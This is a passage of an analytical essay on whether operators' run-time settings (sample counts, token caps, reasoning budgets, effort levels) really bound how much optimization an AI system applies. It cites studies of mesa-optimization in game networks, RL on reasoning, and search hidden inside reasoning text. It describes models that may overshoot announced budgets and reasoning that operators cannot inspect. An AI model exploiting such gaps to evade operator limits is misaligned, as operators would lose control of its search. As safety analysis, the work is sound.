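They conclude that mesa-optimizers exist, and the network does have the required parts: candidate paths, numbers that rate them, and a competition between them. Its internal objective also differs from the training reward, though harmlessly. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path numbers don't depend on length. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target first. A critic might reply that the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score, so the network uses no separate objective. Whether it still counts as a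 mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads "an objective it represents".

More passes also help. In earlier work, Guez and colleagues showed a network of this type the first image of a level ten times before it had to act, which raised its solve rate by 4.7%. An operator can limit the number of passes, but the search within each pass is part of the weights.

### Heuristics or search

The alternative explanation is that these networks apply many learned heuristics, rules of thumb that respond to the current position. This is a serious possibility for Leela. Jenner and colleagues themselves cite evidence that networks of this general type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues found that language models seemed to do arithmetic using many partial rules rather than a general procedure.

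Several details of the chess results also suggest that the network does not use a general search procedure. The component that carries information back from the third move matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Cruz found that it plays a weaker role in other patterns, and that in some of them no single component stood out. A general search procedure would not need different components for each pattern. The opponent's reply also had no clear direct influence when it landed on a square of its own, although any proper search has to consider replies. But Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter, and Cruz's classifiers could detect information about replies. Finally, a program that reliably searched even a few moves ahead would not miss checkmates in two.

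But it is hard to see why a collection of rules about the current position would depend so heavily on one connection between the landing squares of two future moves. Leela's network probably looks a few moves ahead in some tactical positions and relies on heuristics for much of its play. The evidence that it compares several lines of play is weaker. The Sokoban network is closer to a real search, and the evidence for this comes from its weights as well as from the effects of interventions.

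This disagreement matters only for P3, where the results are mildly reassuring about networks like Leela's. A fixed number of layers limits the length of the chain of moves the network can work through, and the evidence of look-ahead fades by the seventh move. Whatever the network does internally, 400 simulations of external search still add 566 points. But the developer sets the number of layers, and the operator has no setting for that limit.

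### How far games resemble language models

The training loop carries over best to language models, since developers use distillation on them too. Sandmann and colleagues point out the parallel with reinforcement learning on reasoning, where training turns successful chains of thought into the model's ordinary behaviour. They also cite two studies of language models in which late layers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This happened after misleading examples in the prompt in one study, and because of a tendency to agree with the user in the other.

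Other features of games are much more favourable to distillation. The rules of chess settle who has won, so a program can generate unlimited training games and score them without error. Scorers for language models are seldom that reliable. A chess position also typically has only about 30 legal moves, few enough to rate them all. There is no reason to expect Jones's factor of 15 to hold for writing software.

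General language models of the time played chess worse than specialized networks. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model trained mainly to continue text, which solved 66.5% of the puzzles and reached an Elo of 1,755 against programs on Lichess. That result is old and is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that training on text alone can produce a fair amount of skill at a game that seems to demand calculation.

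The evidence of look-ahead transfers least to language models. Jenner and colleagues state that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Claims that language models plan internally therefore need separate evidence. "Search off" also means something different for a language model. Leela's policy network must choose a move in one forward pass, whereas a language model limited to one sample may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, with a new forward pass for each token.

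## How much sampling reinforcement learning on reasoning replaces

Taking one sample from a language model instead of many is the nearest equivalent to switching off a game engine's search. But one sample from a model trained with reinforcement learning may replace many samples from the same model before that training. P2, the premise that a single sample is a known and weakly optimized starting point, depends on how many samples that one replaces.

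### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers train language models to reason largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, and the program compares each final answer with the known solution. For a programming task, the program runs unit tests on the model's code. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then updates the model as in the earlier example of eight sampled programs.

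Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a large run of this kind. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token, and it had seen no examples of written-out reasoning before this training. It attempted each problem up to 128 times, and training used a problem only if between 10% and 80% of the attempts succeeded, because the model learns little from comparing attempts when nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.

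If every attempt at a problem fails, every score equals the group's average and the update is zero. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems in a widely used training set.

### The equivalent n of a trained sample

Let p be the chance that the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves a problem in one draw, and let q be the trained model's chance. The equivalent n is the number of base-model draws that would succeed equally often if a perfect checker picked out any correct answer:

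1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = q, so n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%, selection without that training needs n = ln 0.4 / ln 0.95 = 17.9, or about 18 draws, to match it. The number of draws exceeds the 12-fold increase in the success rate because some sets of draws contain several correct answers and others contain none.

| Base model's success rate | Trained model's success rate | Equivalent n |
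|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 5% | 60% | 18 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 916 |
| 0% | 60% | none |
| 20% | 5% | 0.2 |

In the last row, training has made the model worse at the problem, which selection with a perfect checker can never do.

An average success rate over many problems can hide how many base-model draws training replaces. Suppose training raises the average on 100 problems from 10% to 20%. Every problem might have gone from 10% to 20%, which is an equivalent n of 2.1. Or the base model might always solve ten of the problems and never the other 90, and training might have added ten new ones that no number of base-model draws would solve.

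No finite test can prove that a success rate is zero. If the base model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence. If the trained model solves the same problem 60% of the time, those failures show only that the equivalent n is at least about 310.

### Base models catch up when they get enough draws

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a wide range of tasks before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning.

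| Task | Models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23, AIME24 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The largest k was 128 for benchmarks such as MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 for AMC23 and AIME24, which are small sets of competition problems. Both models in each pair used the same prompts and temperature.

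With one draw, the trained models did better. As the number of draws, k, grew, the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of draws. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two especially strong trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME24 but also eventually fell behind.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Yue and colleagues also recorded which problems each version could solve at all.

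| Solved by | AIME24, 1,024 draws | MATH500, 128 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Base model only | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Trained model only | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the base model's lead there is four problems to none. If each of those problems were equally likely to favour either model, a split that uneven would occur one time in eight. The MATH500 result, 18 problems to 5, is better evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100.

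The crossing is less clear in another of their experiments, which trained the same base model with six algorithms. On 821 held-out competition problems, the base model solved 69.1% in 256 draws and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH500, all six were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 draws. But when Yue and colleagues extended one run from 150 to 450 steps, the share of held-out problems solved in 256 draws fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, while the model's success rate with one draw kept rising. The loss of coverage therefore seems to grow with training, at least in runs of this length.

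### The equivalent n shrinks as draws are added

If training had the same effect on every problem as best-of-n with a perfect checker, k draws from the trained model would always match n × k draws from the base model, and the pass@k curves would never cross. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, provide the data to check this. They trained newer Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and drew 512 answers from the base and trained versions for each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The following comparison interpolates between their figures for the smaller model.

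| Draws from the trained model | Problems solved | Base-model draws that solve as many | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 29.6% | 13 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 39.4% | 41 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 51.9% | 122 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 61.4% | 251 | 1.0 |

One trained sample replaces three or four base samples on average, which is less than two bits of selection. The ratio then falls to 1, so training helped little with problems that the base model solves only once in hundreds of attempts, and it probably made some of them harder. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in success rates on individual problems, where training increased both the number of problems with a rate near 100% and the number with a rate of zero.

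The figure of 3.5 is also a count of draws, not adjusted for their length. The trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's averaged 3,248, so 3.5 base answers contain less than twice as much text as one trained answer.

### Whether the reasoning was already in the base model

Yue and colleagues claim not only that the curves cross but also that the trained models' reasoning already lay within the base models' distribution. Part of their evidence is that the base model solved nearly every problem the trained model could. They also measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. For two AIME24 problems, they drew 16 answers from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on them. The trained model's answers had perplexities similar to those of the base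 model's more typical answers.

This evidence is weak. It covers only two problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so a few improbable decisions barely change it. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives ten decisive ones a probability of 1% each and the rest 90% each. The perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 90%, yet the base model would make all ten decisions only once in 10²⁰ attempts.

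Zhang and colleagues found that the gain depends on a small share of the tokens. They ran both models side by side and used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-draw accuracy. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% on its own. Simple rules for inserting "Wait", which the trained model also uses often, made the base model much worse.

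Their result also gives a lower bound on how far the combined system is from the base model. An answer averages 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 substitutions. The base model gives each substituted token a probability of at most one half, because that token is not its first choice. An answer with 250 substitutions is therefore at least 2²⁵⁰ times as likely under the combined system as under the base model, and the KL divergence is at least 170 nats. Best-of-4, which would bring a similar gain in accuracy with a perfect checker, has a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. In the 38 successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, three quarters of the substitutions that changed the text replaced one ordinary word with another. The combined system would count as heavily optimized if measured in nats, but weakly optimized if measured by the equivalent n.

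They also tested whether reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likely answers likelier. Their sampler raised the probability of every answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results. On MATH-500, this improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points but left it roughly 8 to 12 points below that of the trained models. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. The sampler often failed to finish long answers, which may explain part of the shortfall. A more basic difference is that raising probabilities to a power favours answers to which the base model already gives high probability, right or wrong, while reinforcement learning gets information from the checker.

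### Lucky guesses

One objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that guessing can raise pass@k scores when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Guessing also helps the base model more, because its answers vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 16 base-model attempts at a problem produced 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained model.

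Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing. They removed the AIME24 problems that it could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18, and then read the successful attempts at the hardest of these. The base model had solved seven of the hardest problems. One case was ambiguous, and for five of the other six, at least one successful attempt used valid reasoning. The same was true of four out of six for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to account for most of the base model's successes, though the sample is too small to determine how much it contributes to the crossing.

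The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because a random program almost never passes a set of unit tests. Of LiveCodeBench problems 400 to 450, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, and 19 of these were the same. Wrong programs can still pass incomplete tests, as the resampling experiments on HumanEval showed, but this is a smaller problem than a model correctly guessing a three-digit number.

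A correct answer from the trained model doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer or that the answer depends on that reasoning. A fair comparison of the two models would count only correct answers with valid reasoning.

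### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that the runs were too short or used the wrong problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, *ProRL*, which claims that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a curriculum and offers a test for settling such disputes. If accuracy on one draw improves but pass@k at large k does not, training has mainly moved probability among solutions the base model could already reach. If the trained model solves problems that the base model failed with the same large number of draws, training has expanded what the model can solve.

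Long runs could plausibly pass this test by improving the model in stages. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, too rarely to pass Microsoft AI's filter. Practice on other problems might raise the rate to 10%, an equivalent n of 10.5. The problem then passes the filter, and direct training might raise the rate to 80%, a further factor of 15.3. The equivalent n for both stages is the product, 160. Each stage starts from the improved model, as in repeated rounds of best-of-4, so a long run can reach a large equivalent n without learning from a very rare success.

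This account is weakest in assuming that practice on other problems helps. Qu and colleagues tested this assumption by training a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easier ones. At first the model improved on the hard problems faster than one trained on those problems alone, but it then levelled off at a lower performance. They attribute this to interference, in which updates that improve performance on problems the model already solves can slow progress on the others.

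During training, their own method shows the model the beginning of a human-written solution to a hard problem and has it continue from there. The model learns from the attempts that succeed with this help, and some of the skill carries over to solving the problem without help. On a set of hard training problems, this method solved 10% more than ordinary reinforcement learning, measured by pass@16. On two mathematics competitions from 2025, success reached up to 58% with one draw and 83% with 16, compared with 48% and 77% for the starting model. The starting model could still overtake the trained one at 1,000 draws, so these figures don't refute Yue and colleagues. But a developer who supplies parts of solutions is no longer limited to what the base model finds on its own. Distillation from a stronger model removes the same limit. When Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on another model's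 reasoning, it stayed ahead of its base model at every number of draws they tested.

The loss of coverage also depends on what the developer rewards. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) trained models to maximize the chance that at least one of several draws succeeds. Compared with an earlier method with the same aim, theirs improved pass@256 by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another. Qu and colleagues found that such objectives don't help with problems the model almost never solves, because there is still no success to learn from.

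The experiment in which Zhang and colleagues combined two models points to the same conclusion. With 256 draws, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Some of what the trained model learned is therefore more widely useful than its own pass@k curve indicates.

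### Combining skills into new ones

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that training improves small sub-tasks that the model can already solve, which then combine into long solutions the base model never produced. The arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a problem needs ten steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. To have the same chance of at least one success, the base model would need about 6.5 attempts at a single step but about 73,000 at the whole problem.

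A test with 1,024 draws would almost certainly show that the trained model can solve this problem and the base model can't, so the training would count as adding a new ability. Raising the number of draws to a million would almost certainly turn up a base-model solution, and the same training would then count as making an old ability more reliable. Part of the dispute is therefore about how large k should be. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they defend their choice of k as feasible in practice.

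The example assumes that training improves each step separately and that the improvements carry over to new combinations. The interference Qu and colleagues observed is a reason to doubt that this happens reliably. If composition were common in the runs Yue and colleagues studied, many more problems should have appeared in the row for the trained model only. But those runs were short, and their training problems were not chosen to build up skills in this way.

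### What researchers have tested at frontier scale

Yue and colleagues wanted to include the leading models of 2025 but mostly couldn't. OpenAI had not released the base model behind o1. Qwen3-235B had gone through several kinds of training, so they could not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero ran too slowly on their hardware for hundreds of draws per problem. They settled on Mistral's Magistral-Medium, which was close to the frontier at the time and had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. With one draw, it solved about seven more AIME24 problems and eight more AIME25 problems than its starting model, and the gap narrowed steadily as the number of draws increased.

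The shrinking advantage has held up on one near-frontier model from 2025 and on the small Qwen3 models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026. The perplexity analysis and the hand-checked reasoning come only from small models. Yue and colleagues leave open whether the pattern would persist if developers used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

These experiments are far from current practice. Zhang and colleagues' trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 22.9% of AIME 2025 with one draw, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Microsoft AI reports 97.0% on the same competition after thousands of training steps, with answers of up to 128,000 tokens. Its training curves show only single-draw accuracy, so they don't show how many draws the starting model would have needed to match the trained one. A crossing on that competition would also be hard to detect, because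 the starting model could lead by at most three points. Settling the question for such models would require harder problems and access to both the starting and trained models.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

A separate argument for P2 is that reinforcement learning receives too little information to change a model much. If the starting model, the problems and the random numbers used in training are fixed, only the sequence of passes and fails can affect the result. N attempts allow at most 2ᴺ sequences, so training can end in at most 2ᴺ different models, and each attempt contributes at most one bit.

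Usually it contributes less. An attempt with success rate p yields on average

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.29 bits at 5%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and nothing at zero. Microsoft AI trained on at most 12,000 attempts per step. The passes and fails from 1,000 steps therefore hold at most 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, which is tiny next to a network with a trillion parameters.

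This limit is real, but it doesn't support P2, because training stores its bits once and they then affect every answer. In the earlier example of a 20-step program, the base model chooses the riskier of two equally likely options at every step in about one program in a million. If training stores one bit in the model, a preference for the riskier option, the model writes the riskiest program every time, which is 20 bits of optimization power in each answer. At 100,000 answers a day, that one stored bit produces two million bits of selection daily.

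A model that memorized the answers to 1,000 AIME problems would need about 10,000 bits to store them and would be no better at any other problem.

The word "Alright" shows that a few bits can have a large effect. Choosing it from the model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens takes fewer than 18 bits, yet it recovered about a third of what reinforcement learning had added. The model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and this small amount of information was enough to make it use more of what it had learned. The limit means, for example, that 1,000 passes and fails cannot teach a model a million random digits, but it does not cap how strongly the model pushes toward a goal.

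### What each side implies for P2

Suppose Yue and colleagues are right about a given model, and its base version needs no more than about 1,000 draws to solve any problem the trained version solves. The base version's success rate on each of these problems is then probably not far below one in 1,000, so training has made correct answers at most about 1,000 times as likely. That is at most roughly 10 bits of selection, and the average is much lower. P2 looks reasonable for such a model on typical problems. On the hardest ones, training may still account for more selection than the 4 bits that a run-time cap of 16 draws allows.

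If composition or long training produces solutions that the base model would need tens of thousands of draws to find, P2 fails by a wide margin for those problems. If the base model cannot solve a problem at all, the starting level cannot be expressed as a number of draws. In both cases, the operator's setting is n = 1.

The dispute is also only about correct answers. The equivalent n for mathematics gives no information about how much more likely training has made a rare harmful output. By the earlier formula, a drift penalty of strength β could in principle cap that increase at a factor of e^(1/β). But Yue and colleagues left this penalty out of their comparison of algorithms, following two earlier training recipes, and Qu and colleagues also train without it by default. When Yue and colleagues did add one, they set β to 0.001, which gives a cap of e¹⁰⁰⁰. An operator who knew that a model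 was trained with such a penalty would still have no useful limit on what a single sample might contain.

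## Search inside the reasoning text, and limits on its length

P3 is the premise that the settings limit any further search within a single sample. A model that reasons in writing can search at length within one sample, so P3 depends on the settings that affect how much it writes. Operators have several of these, but most don't impose a limit.

### How one sample can contain many attempts

Suppose the harness in the calendar bug example is set to draw a single answer. In its reasoning, the model might first guess that the function compares end times with "less than" where it needs "less than or equal". It works through the user's example by hand with that change, finds that the last booking still disappears, and drops the idea. It then checks the sorting step, notices that two bookings with the same start time overwrite each other, and drafts a repair. That repair breaks recurring bookings,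 so the model writes another. The harness receives one program and counts one sample, but the model has considered three repairs and rejected two.

AI companies describe their products in much the same way. According to OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models*, the company's models use reasoning tokens to consider multiple approaches before they answer. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* says that at higher effort, the model may try an approach, check the result and redo what failed before the user sees a first reply.

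A model can make many attempts. If proposing and checking a candidate repair takes 100 tokens, 8,000 tokens of reasoning can hold 80 candidates, and 16 such samples can hold 1,280. Suppose each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being correct, and the model and the harness always identify a correct one.

| Samples drawn by the harness | Candidates in each sample | Total candidates | Chance of a correct repair | Bits of selection |
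|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 15% | 4 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 55% | 6.3 |
| 16 | 80 | 1,280 | over 99.99% | 10.3 |

A system set to n = 1 with 80 candidates in its reasoning therefore searches more than a system set to n = 16 whose model outputs the first candidate it generates. The factor-n bound still holds in the last row because it compares 16 samples with one, but it does not measure the 6.3 bits of selection inside each sample.

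Both assumptions are simplifications. After one repair fails, a model can use the result to propose a better one, which makes search in the reasoning text more efficient than independent draws. But the model can also keep trying variations of the same wrong idea, which makes the search less efficient.

The model also scores its own repairs, and it makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct repair but also 5% of the wrong ones, and stops at the first repair it accepts. After up to 80 candidates, it returns a correct program 17% of the time and a wrong one 83% of the time. Repeated sampling has the same problem with incomplete tests, except that here the harness has no record of how many candidates the model rejected before accepting one.

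An operator usually can't count the candidates either. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a request used but shows only an optional summary of their content. The number of tokens per candidate can also vary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that developed its own shorthand while it played unfamiliar puzzle games. It wrote a plan of three moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". If shorthand like this cut a candidate from 100 tokens to 20, the same 8,000 tokens would hold 400 candidates instead of 80.

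### Discarding bad candidates early

A model can also save tokens by giving up sooner on ideas that won't work. In the example, suppose the model still spends 100 tokens on a correct repair but abandons a wrong one after 20. The average candidate then takes 20.8 tokens, so the operator's unchanged limit of 8,000 tokens allows about 385 candidates instead of 80, and the chance of finding a correct repair rises from 55% to 98%. Even if the model wrongly abandons 30% of the correct repairs, the chance is still about 93%.

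There is evidence that the start of a solution often shows whether the rest is worth writing. *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning* (Salmani, Javanmard and colleagues, 2026) studies harnesses that start many solutions, stop them all after a short opening, and finish only the most promising. Finishing 64 solutions of 8,000 tokens each takes 512,000 tokens, while stopping them all after 500 tokens and finishing eight takes 92,000. A harness can choose the eight with a simple classifier that predicts success from the network's activations.

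The eight attempts with the highest predictions tend to resemble one another and fail together, so Salmani and colleagues instead pick the set most likely to contain at least one success. Their method did better than earlier ones on eight openly available reasoning models. In these experiments the pruning happens outside the model, where an operator can see how many solutions the harness started and kept. But the classifier reads the model's own activations, so some of the information needed to abandon a bad attempt is already inside the network. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to act on that information without changing any run-time setting.

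Training can also improve which candidates a model proposes. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) had a model with 7 billion parameters list up to ten different approaches to a mathematics problem in a single text. A second model with 32 billion parameters then produced 128 answers, about 13 for each approach. The researchers trained only the small model and rewarded it when the large one succeeded.

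The large model generated 128 new answers to each of 1,000 problems that it had failed 128 times in a row. It solved 19.0% of them without a list of approaches and 39.2% with the trained small model's lists. An operator who counted only the answers would see 128 in both cases. The lists also helped a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer, so the small model had learned something about searching that didn't depend on the large model it was paired with.

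Labiad and colleagues also give a reason for caution about such results. When they repeated an earlier experiment with lists of approaches, they found that the lists' reported advantage came mostly from a weak baseline, whose sampling settings had kept the answers too similar. With a higher temperature and fewer tokens excluded from sampling, plain repeated sampling did as well as the lists or slightly better. Their own comparison uses settings that allow more varied answers for both methods.

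### Hard caps, announced budgets and effort levels

Providers offer three kinds of control over the length of reasoning, and they differ in who enforces them.

| Kind of setting | Examples | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Anthropic's `max_tokens`, OpenAI's `max_output_tokens` | The provider's software stops the output |
| Announced budget | Anthropic's `task_budget`, Google's `thinkingBudget` | The model tries to finish in time and may overshoot |
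| Effort level | "low", "medium", "high" and so on | There is no fixed limit |

A hard cap limits reasoning and answer tokens combined, and it stops the model even if it hasn't finished. OpenAI warns that the output can end before the model has written any visible answer, leaving the customer to pay for the reasoning alone. It recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. That is enough for 250 candidates at 100 tokens each, so a cap high enough for reliable service only loosely limits search.

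The second kind of setting tells the model its budget and relies on the model to comply. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown, visible only to the model, that the provider inserts into the conversation. The countdown covers everything the model reads and writes over a long task, including tool results. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may exceed it to avoid stopping in the middle of an action. If the budget is plainly too small, the model may refuse the task or do only part of it. Google likewise notes that its Gemini models may use more or fewer reasoning tokens than the operator specifies.

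Anthropic's *Effort* defines an effort level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model can skip reasoning on simple problems but still reasons on sufficiently difficult ones. How much it reasons therefore depends partly on how difficult it judges the problem to be, and the setting allows the most search on the hardest problems. Google's lowest level for Gemini, "minimal", doesn't guarantee that reasoning is off either.

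In a forum post titled *thinkingLevel*, a user of one Gemini model reported that trivial prompts at the "low" level occasionally produced more than 60,000 reasoning tokens. This single report is unconfirmed, and the user apparently had a search tool switched on, but a hard cap is meant to stop this kind of failure.

The developer decides what each level means and can change it. Anthropic advises customers not to carry over their settings from Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5, because the same level no longer produces the same amount of reasoning. The default can also change. In May 2026, Anthropic documented "high" as the default. Claude Opus 5.5 later defaulted to "medium", so an operator who had never set a level moved down one level by switching models.

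A level can also change the number of agents. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's "max" level gives the model more time to explore alternatives and revise, and the level above it, "ultra", coordinates four agents in parallel by default. "Ultra" therefore adds a form of parallel search that an operator would expect to control separately, and the operator might mistake it for a longer version of "max".

### Experiments that control the length directly

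Researchers have used both software and training to control the length of a model's reasoning. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 worked solutions and then used software to control how long it reasoned. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserted the marker that ends it, so the model had to answer at once. To lengthen it, the software deleted that marker whenever the model produced it and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work.

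Lengthening the reasoning in this way raised s1's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, which is weak evidence by itself. Repeating the method more often brought no further gain and could send the model into loops. The method also seems to work only if the model has learned to use the extra time, since it worsened the performance of the base model that Zhang and colleagues tested.

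Aggarwal and Welleck trained length control into a model instead. Their model, L1, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads a target length in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, its reward for each answer was

1 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise − α × |target length − actual length|.

If α is 0.0003, an answer that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, so training rewards the model for fitting its reasoning to the available space. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored about 20 percentage points higher on mathematics than s1, which cuts reasoning off at the limit. This is most likely because a forced cut-off interrupts reasoning planned for a longer text, while L1 plans for a short one from the start.

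Ma and colleagues got a similar gain without any training. They filled in the reasoning section of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so the model went directly to its final solution. With about 700 tokens available, it correctly answered 51.3% of the problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, compared with 28.9% when it reasoned in the usual way. This shows that the usual reasoning style wastes many tokens when the token limit is tight. It doesn't show how the model performs with no reasoning text, because the final solutions still contained written steps.

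All three experiments used models that are small or old by current standards, so I don't expect the exact gains to carry over. The more lasting result is about how to interpret a test of a token cap.

When an operator cuts a model off at 1,000 tokens and its accuracy collapses, part of the collapse comes from the interruption. A different prompt, or a later model trained for short token budgets, can recover much of the loss under the same cap, so the collapse does not show the limit of what such models can do at that length.

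### One model at different effort levels

Effort levels clearly matter within one model, which is the argument for relying on them. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It used two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

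| Effort level | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

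With the Standard harness, raising the level from "low" to "max" more than triples the score, so an operator could weaken the system by lowering the level within that range. But "none" scores twice as high as "low", so lowering the level from "low" to "none" would make the system stronger.

Unexpectedly, the highest effort level has the lowest cost in both columns, perhaps because a model that plans carefully needs fewer moves and fewer repeated attempts. Raising the effort level for each request therefore does not necessarily increase the total computation for a task.

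With the Provider Adapter harness, the effort level hardly affects the score. Scores are near 100%, which leaves little room for differences, so harder games might still separate the levels. But Astra at "none" with this harness scores 34 points higher than Astra at "max" with the other harness. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. The memory that the harness gives the model made more difference here than the effort level the operator set.

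OpenAI found the same effect in its previous model. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at "max" in both cases, scored roughly three times as high and used fewer output tokens once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI ran this test on its own product. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted such settings as fair if all customers can use them, and asked only for clear reporting of settings and costs.

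At the upper effort levels, more reasoning often improves scores only slightly, so a cap there saves money and removes little capability. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model scored 88.3% at "high" and 90.4% at "max" on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, and 97.5% at both levels on the original set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical when a single model gets more time to reason.

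### Different models at the same effort level

The case against relying on effort levels comes from comparing successive models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol held the ARC-AGI-3 record in July 2026 with 7.8% at "max". About two months later, Astra reached 62.7% at "max" with the Standard harness. At "low", Astra scored 17.5%, more than twice Sol's best. An operator who switched from Sol at "max" to Astra at "low" would have ended up with a stronger system.

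The same pattern appears in Anthropic's advice to customers. Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5 at its lower levels often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh", and it rates Claude Sonnet 5 at "medium" as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at "high". Anthropic has a commercial interest in making such claims, but Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests models, reports a similar trend. It found that Claude Opus 5 at "high" and "xhigh" can outperform Claude Opus 4.8 at a lower cost per task.

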